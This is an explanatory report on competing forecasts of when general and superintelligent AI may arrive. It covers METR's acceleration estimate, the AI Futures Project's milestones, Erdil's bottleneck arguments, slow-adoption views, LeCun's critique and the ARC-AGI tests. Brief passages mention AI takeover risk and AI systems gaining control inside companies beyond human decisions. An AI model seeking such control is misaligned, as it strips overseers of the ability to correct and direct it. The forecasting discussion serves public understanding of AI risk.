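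The present speed-up is uncertain, although it should be the easiest input to pin down because it isn't a forecast. The evidence Kokotajlo considered ranged from a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study, which METR thought was too low, to an average of 4 in an Anthropic staff survey. Moving from 1.2 to 4 brings AC forward by about 20 months, so much of the disagreement about timing in this calculation comes from disagreement about how useful AI is now.

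The calculation also assumes steady exponential growth. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AC approaches, because AI speeds up its own development and even the last coding tasks are eventually automated. If a few tasks remained that only people could do well, those tasks would limit overall progress, and growth in uplift would slow instead.

### The authors' forecasts in August

Each author combined the three methods and then adjusted the result by judgement. All of them assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. Their forecasts for AC were as follows:

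| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They largely agreed on how soon AC might come but disagreed on how late. Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for modelling mistakes and shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone. His own median was 2030, and by August 2026 he thought his judgement had been better than the model's. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, partly because AI's honesty and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

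Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

### What changed in November

In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

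Every author now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Lifland gave AC only an even chance of arriving by January 2030, and SAR is a harder milestone. Several sources of evidence influenced the authors, but METR's report mattered most, so the new forecasts depend heavily on an assessment of one company.

The 1.7-fold acceleration refers to AI progress as a whole, which is much harder to speed up than coding, the subject of the twofold speed-up that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference using METR's rounder figure of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation.

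Effective compute grows partly through more computation and partly through better software. If each used to supply half of that growth, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

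Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour under a standard economic formula. Making software progress two to three times faster then takes about four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour over time. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies research labour by ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

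With a speed-up of 10 and a five-month doubling time, the August formula gives AC in about five months, or April 2027, rather than May 2028. This is only an illustration, since Cotra's figure covers all research work, not just coding. But it shows how much a higher estimate of AI's current usefulness can change the forecast, even if the later growth rate stays the same.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR itself:

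| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
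| A simple model by Tom Davidson, in which better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods share a lot of evidence. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and the authors say its staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors also think some methods are too cautious, because extending a straight line or a steady exponential ignores any further speed-up from automation.

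The forecasters got the February date by running the model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs that matched the acceleration they had inferred from METR's report. In those runs, AI typically has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, with further automation still to come. But such runs were very unlikely under the model. Either the world is one of those unlikely cases, or the model is wrong in a way that discarding runs cannot fix. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because it meant the acceleration had grown less steeply.

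They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also warn that they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Some press coverage gives a much later date. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. The article was already out of date, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues had brought their forecasts forward in April and August. It also gave the wrong starting median. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year when they published *AI 2027*, and that their medians were somewhat later. In a debate on 27 November, reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026),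 Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expected superintelligence in 2027.

### Does better AI research lead to better everything?

Even strong evidence that SAR will arrive in 2027 would not show how long TED-AI would take after that. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, after writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone on the same path, so in the model, faster AI research brings it closer. People who expect general AI much later often dispute this step because they think AI will need data from other fields, which researchers inside an AI company cannot collect simply by working faster. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings should not change their minds about this.

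ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model to see how much the objection matters. The adapted model separates two kinds of research taste. One is the ability to tell whether an improvement in a small experiment will survive in a large one, which researchers can check by running the large experiment. The other is the ability to tell whether a better test score reflects something people actually want, which is much harder to check.

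If both kinds of taste improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, about 20 months later. That is a large delay for a 2027 forecast, but it still puts TED-AI decades before the survey dates. The result depends on hard-to-check judgement improving at some steady rate, and the half-standard-deviation figure is assumed rather than measured.

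### Paul Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano reached a similar view on a different milestone, superintelligence. On 16 November 2026, he put the chance of it arriving within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow down. He meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, and previously led work on that problem at OpenAI. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave the interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), though he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

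This is more demanding than TED-AI, which only has to match top experts. Christiano's one-in-three estimate is therefore close to the AI Futures forecasts, and may be more aggressive than the lowest of them. It still implies a chance of about two in three that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

Christiano's main reason is the automation of AI development, which he expects to increase both the amount and the quality of labour going into AI research very quickly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The mathematical results are a separate kind of evidence from METR's estimate, since outsiders can check a proof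 without relying on a company's account of its own progress. But proofs are unusually easy to verify, so they are weaker evidence about work where nobody can quickly tell good answers from bad ones.

Christiano also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would struggle to compete with it. This is his reply to people who think AI will have to learn each field by working in it. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it would not need to master every job before leaving the data centre.

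The AI Futures authors want the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. If companies followed this advice, the forecasts' main condition would no longer hold, so a lack of SAR in 2027 would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

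### Company leaders and "AGI 2027"

Heads of AI companies were predicting early dates before most of this evidence existed. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. They cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

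Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its definition draws on Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that the forecast was too imprecise and unlikely to come true.

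Anthropic made a narrower statement in early November 2026, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting such progress. A company has legal reasons to be careful in such a document, but it also has reasons to mention every risk it can think of. The threshold concerns the speed of research, and a company could cross it years before it had general AI.

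Company leaders have a commercial interest in predicting early dates, but their recent record is fairly good. Todd found that things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. That is a reason to take their short-range forecasts seriously, but it is little help in predicting when general AI will arrive, which may be far beyond current systems.

In his State of AI Report of October 2026, Nathan Benaich made nine predictions for the following 12 months, the last of which was just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to grade it, since Benaich doesn't define AGI. Benaich graded two of his previous ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he requires all of them to be met, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

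Someone who thinks current language models are already general could have marked the prediction correct when it appeared, while someone who uses the LEAP definition would require far more. Benaich writes in the report's launch post that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, and he wants to see AI get better at choosing experiments. That fits a belief that the research feedback loop is close, but an important part of the case for 2027 depends on progress that hasn't happened yet.

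### A more cautious reading of the same evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, accepts much of this argument but thinks the AI Futures Project has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to SAR had appeared by the end of 2028.

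He also doubts that METR's report should have changed people's minds so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid internal development, and he thinks many forecasters were belatedly correcting earlier mistakes. Their new dates may be more accurate, but the change was large partly because their old dates were too late. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. Past measurements are noisy, and a small error in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast by years. He therefore wants plans that would work whether SAR arrived in 2027 or later.

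## The view that bottlenecks and institutions put general AI or its effects further off

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work on forecasting at Epoch AI, doubts the feedback loop behind the forecasts for 2027. He thinks AI that does AI research would probably soon run short of computing power and real-world data. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take time to change.

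### Erdil's forecast

Erdil gave his current forecast in the November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Most of the disagreement is about a software-only singularity, in which the feedback loop fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months without more chips or much more real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20% and thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. He and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even the lower one warrants serious planning.

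Erdil now expects automation much sooner than he did in 2023. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November of that year, he, Cotra and Kokotajlo each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or 2063. By April 2025 Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work by around 2045. His 2040 date is for full automation, which is probably at least as demanding, so his forecast has moved more than 20 years earlier in three years. Kokotajlo's 2023 median was late 2027, close to what he expects now.

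### Why more ideas may not be enough

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need computing power, which better software cannot supply. He adds that many of the most important software improvements work only in very large models, so researchers with few chips can neither discover nor use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, he would expect software progress to slow.

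A simple calculation shows how much a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of everything else, can matter. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20% unchanged. The first 80 days shrink to eight, but the other 20 remain. The project now takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by:

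S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does that share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Even an infinitely fast AI could make the first project at most five times faster, because the 20 unchanged days would remain. As AI gets faster, it soon becomes more important to widen the range of work it can do than to speed up the work it already does.

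The formula assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same proportions, and they usually don't. After the speed-up, the unchanged 20 days make up 71% of the project, so people have a strong reason to cut them. If researchers had spent those days waiting for experiments, they could use the faster analysis to choose their experiments more carefully and run half as many. The project would then take 18 days, 5.6 times faster than it was originally. AI may also learn to do some of the remaining work, which would move the project down the table.

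How much extra labour can speed up software progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Under Cotra's square-root formula, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times faster, and more labour would speed it up further. If instead thinking and experiments each take half the time and neither can replace the other, the same increase makes progress less than twice as fast. Much of the dispute over a software-only singularity is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

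Erdil acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had settled this question. He called his arguments "not very strong" and thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if they failed. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's AI computing power no more than doubled. He now gives a similar scenario at least a 10% chance within three years, which brings him somewhat closer to Kokotajlo's view.

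Running AI researchers also takes computing power that a company could use for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore argues that it makes sense to run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. On this argument, the large gains begin only when AI has better research taste than anyone on the staff. The AI Futures Project also treats taste as decisive, but expects AI to acquire it within a year or so.

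Cost could slow progress further. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said he expects the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient. A full intelligence explosion would then come years, rather than months, after the first automated researcher.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a science-fiction author known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, tries to measure the strength of the feedback loop in which each improvement in AI leads to another. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, if each improvement leads to another one a fifth as large, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25, so the loop adds 25% to the first improvement and then fades. For progress to sustain itself, each improvement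 has to produce another at least as large.

Naam published this in September 2026, about six weeks before METR reported how much faster Anthropic's research had become, so his estimate may already be too low. He said that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

### Jobs made of unlike tasks

Erdil also thinks people underestimate how much a job involves. He and Tamay Besiroglu spoke to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), soon after founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel had invested. Erdil said that booking flights and hotels, which people imagine is all travel agents do, takes up a small part of their time, so an AI that could do it would not replace them.

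Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of steps like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything people do in the physical world is made up of simple movements, and the difficulty lies in combining them. He applies this to AI research too. Researchers handle a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting results, so he doubts that automating their work will be much easier than automating remote work in general. If he is right, the AI Futures Project is wrong to expect AI research to be automated first.

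Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained roughly one broad ability for every thousandfold increase in the computation used to train the largest models. Since AlexNet, that computation had grown by a factor of one billion to ten billion, and AI had gained about three such abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about things like mathematics and code. He thought computation could grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centres and chip factories took a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that growth would add one more ability, but he listed several that might still be missing, such as staying coherent over very long tasks and acting independently.

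This calculation is loose, because anyone who divided "language" into translation, conversation and summarising would count more abilities and find that each took less computation. Patel also pointed out that some recent gains needed little extra computation, with only about 1% more turning a text predictor into a useful chatbot. Besiroglu answered that such steps look easy only because of the enormous investment that came before them, and that nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015. But that investment has now been made, so further skills may also need little extra computation.

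Besiroglu also said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a new game from Steam, an online games shop, and play it to the end without having seen it in training. At the time, Erdil thought AI was still very far from this. He gave the example of Claude, which could get stuck in a cave for 48 hours while playing *Pokémon Red*, even though it could probably have told a human player how to get out.

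In November 2026 Erdil predicted that AI could beat any game on Steam by the following year. He also expected it to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. He therefore expects AI to pass his former colleague's test 13 years before his median date for full automation. The two forecasts are consistent if a game is far simpler than a job, but they show how quickly AI is approaching a test that both men recently considered distant.

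### Where the 20-year estimate came from

The 2025 essay based its date partly on revenue. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, and estimated the wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year. He assumed the AI industry would earn this much if it could do all of that work, and he used the chip company NVIDIA's sales to measure the industry's size.

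If those sales kept growing at their average rate, they would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 they had grown linearly, by about $20 billion in annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil considered the 250-year estimate far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and growth slows by 30% after each one, seven doublings take 26 years instead of seven.

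He based this slowdown on the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice in the next 25 years. AI revenue might follow the same path, but Anthropic's was growing tenfold a year and showed no sign of slowing by August 2026. The method also measures only what customers pay, so it would miss a system that an AI company first used internally.

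Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, reached a similar date by comparing AI chips with human brains. He begins from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and the reverse. He notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

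He therefore expects AI's advantage to shrink as it moves on to tasks that evolution has made people good at. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks. He reasoned that on the hardest tasks, AI would at first need about as much computation as a brain, which he put at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, all the world's brains together perform roughly 10²⁵ operations per second. In late 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equal to only about four million brains.

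He calculated that AI would reach 10²⁶ operations per second in 20 years, about ten times the total for all human brains, if chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them. But nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much computation a brain does. AI could also transform research without a digital copy of every worker, because a few million excellent digital researchers would far outnumber those AI companies employ now.

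Moravec's paradox is also disputed. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's site AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody had ever properly checked the paradox, despite its popularity. So not everyone who shares Erdil's doubts about a sudden takeoff accepts his reasons.

Erdil still expects rapid acceleration once AI has automated much of the economy, because a growing economy can supply the chips, energy and data that better software cannot. Besiroglu compares the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower grew enormously, but farming, transport, finance and cities did too, and each depended on the others.

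### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues are less interested in when AI will be able to do all these jobs. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of change in society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly models improve.

The three researchers group views on AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, since they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. So do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. The "missing quadrant" is the people who take both seriously, and the researchers have founded an organisation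 called STABL to work on it.

The main example is medicine. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took six, an AI that found drugs instantly would still leave patients waiting six years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials are a real bottleneck, but they ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. People respond to Amdahl's law in the same way, by saying that the slow part need not stay slow. But changing how a country approves medicines can take many years, while rearranging laboratory experiments may take weeks.

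Narayanan and Kapoor had introduced much of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They counted even important technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They objected to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They also expected AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, with use lagging decades behind invention.

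Electricity is a good precedent. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but American factories saw most of the productivity gains in the 1920s, after owners had moved from just replacing the steam engine to redesigning the factories.

The 2026 essay still expects slow adoption but changes the emphasis. The earlier essay offered an alternative to thinking of AI as a potential superintelligence, a position Narayanan defended against Kokotajlo in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). The newer essay expects capabilities to keep improving quickly and says its authors take recursive self-improvement seriously, though they disagree with the model of progress behind most forecasts of it. They plan to test repeatedly whether AI can do open-ended research. They also emphasise institutional reform more and criticise people who try to preserve the status quo for its own sake.

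### Why AI companies need not wait

The main weakness of an argument from slow adoption is that AI research may not depend on other organisations adopting AI. A hospital has to deal with regulators, insurers and patients before it changes how it works, but an AI company can give its researchers a new model on the day training ends, because it writes the software, owns the computers and employs the users. Its AI could in principle go through several rounds of self-improvement before most other businesses had reorganised around the first.

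Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, partly because AI learns poorly on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his earlier complaint that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he points out that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, even though neither is general in the way people are. He argues that if AI researchers could make that much progress in a single year, the resulting AI would soon be able to edit videos too. He cites the transformer as a precedent, because its inventors wanted better machine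 translation and the same design was later used to write text and generate images.

Patel's argument depends on AI research having good scores to aim at. He suggests several, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a score that AI cannot game is most of the work of building general AI, and that it takes data and training environments that Patel assumes AI will provide.

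Patel responded with a study he had commissioned on models' initial training on text. It found that better data had contributed more than better network designs between 2019 and 2026. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it more carefully and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. The study is useful evidence against Erdil's view that data will be a bottleneck, but it covers only initial training on public datasets. It provides little evidence about skills that people rarely write down, such as calming an angry client or noticing that a patient looks wrong.

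In a related objection, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If that continues, AI companies will hit a bottleneck of their own, however quickly they adopt each new model.

Slow adoption is also a poor guide to effects that don't require anyone's consent. A hospital that refuses to use AI can still be the target of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on making the models safe.

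### When a capability exists and when it matters

Erdil's argument is mostly about when AI will be able to do the work, while Kapoor and colleagues' is about when that ability will change society. Either could be right without the other. If TED-AI arrived in 2028, Erdil's median would have been far too late, but courts and hospitals might still take decades to reorganise around it. If it arrived only in 2040 and employers adopted it within a year, Erdil would have been about right, and Kapoor and colleagues would have overestimated the obstacles to adoption.

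Erdil and Besiroglu think the economy could double every year once AI has automated most work. But Kapoor and colleagues see little precedent for factories, power stations and laws changing as fast as that growth would require.

Most of the milestones in this debate do not include adoption, so the missing-quadrant argument is not evidence against reaching them early. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect TED-AI in 2028. Mowshowitz therefore separates the time until a capability exists from the time until it affects the physical world. He also lists a third date, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If AI systems gained enough control inside a few companies, this could happen before the rest of the economy had changed much.

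## Two views of today's systems: something essential is missing, or they are already general

People who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about whether it is already general. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, takes this as a guess about how people will look back on the moment, because Brockman never said Astra had passed a test for general AI. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

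Huang sells the chips behind the AI boom, so he had a commercial reason to make the claim. But four academics writing in *Nature* had reached much the same conclusion about weaker models seven months earlier. Their critics think today's systems lack something that more training of the same kind will not provide.

### The abilities that critics say are missing

The most obvious gap is in learning from experience. Developers fix a model's weights when training ends. The model can use anything in the current conversation, but afterwards it keeps nothing unless the surrounding software saves notes. Dwarkesh Patel focused on this gap in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated their work five out of ten. They often improved halfway through a session, after he had rewritten a few paragraphs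 for them, but lost that improvement when the session closed.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument, so nobody learns to play no matter how good the instructions become.

A second complaint is that AI needs far too many examples. In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The teenager also has some sixteen years' experience of how objects move, so the comparison somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, though LeCun would say that machines lack exactly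 this experience.

Planning far ahead is difficult for AI models partly because it is hard to train. If a task takes a model two hours, nobody can judge whether it succeeded until the two hours are up, so each training attempt takes far more computation than one that produces a short answer. Patel used this argument in 2025 to doubt that AI would soon do a small company's taxes from start to finish.

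Long tasks also expose unreliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better.

### LeCun's argument from a child's eyes

LeCun thinks these weaknesses all arise because language models learn about the world from descriptions of it. In an interview that IT之家 reported on 30 November 2026, he supported this with a calculation. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion. At three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens are 90 terabytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second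 to the brain, which comes to 115 terabytes. So a small child has seen about as much raw data as the largest models have read.

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His arithmetic about how much data a child sees is right, but it is weak support for that conclusion. Most of that visual data carries little new information, because what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of it and still develop general intelligence. Current models also learn from images, sound, and the results of their own actions in software, so "text alone" no longer describes them well.

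LeCun's broader claim is harder to answer. He told the Seoul meeting that language models do not reliably grasp physical laws or predict what an action will lead to (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He wants systems with a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that a machine can use to try out actions before taking them. His company, AMI Labs, is building one with a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next in a video rather than every pixel. LeCun expects the next breakthrough to come from such systems and not from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). His company would benefit if he is right, and the people who disagree with him often have a similar commercial interest in their own view.

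LeCun says that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean site iNews24. That exception is important because mathematics and software make up a large part of AI research. Someone who expects AI to automate that research could accept nearly everything LeCun says about robots and cars and still expect general AI soon.

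### What 475 researchers said about scaling

People who say that most experts side with the critics usually cite AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and a survey of 475 people supplemented their work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and just over half were in North America. The result now quoted most often, which Van der Weij highlighted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

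This opinion is about one route to general AI and gives no date. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030 through some new method could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who thought AGI impossible. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, shows that someone can question this route without giving up on general AI. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that another age of research would begin in 2026. He also runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, so he evidently does not think the goal is out of reach.

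It is also unclear what "current approaches" covered. Developers were then just starting to rely on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Some respondents may have counted these methods, while others may have pictured only bigger networks trained on more text. If the 2026 models improved mainly because of the newer methods, the 76% could have been right about scaling and still been surprised by the result. In the same survey, 77% said they would put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI, which suggests that many of them were not working towards it.

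### ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created a test for the abilities that some people think today's systems lack. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the success of ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence. A model that has seen thousands of similar exam questions can pass the exam without being able to handle anything new. So his test uses puzzles that need very little knowledge and that nobody can prepare for by memorising answers. His organisation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

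In the first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might fill each closed outline with the colour of the dot inside it. The harder puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. An answer counts only if every square is correct, and the score is the share of puzzles solved. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

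ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions to see what they do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A system that finishes a level by trial and error, using ten times as many actions as one that understands it quickly, gets much less credit.

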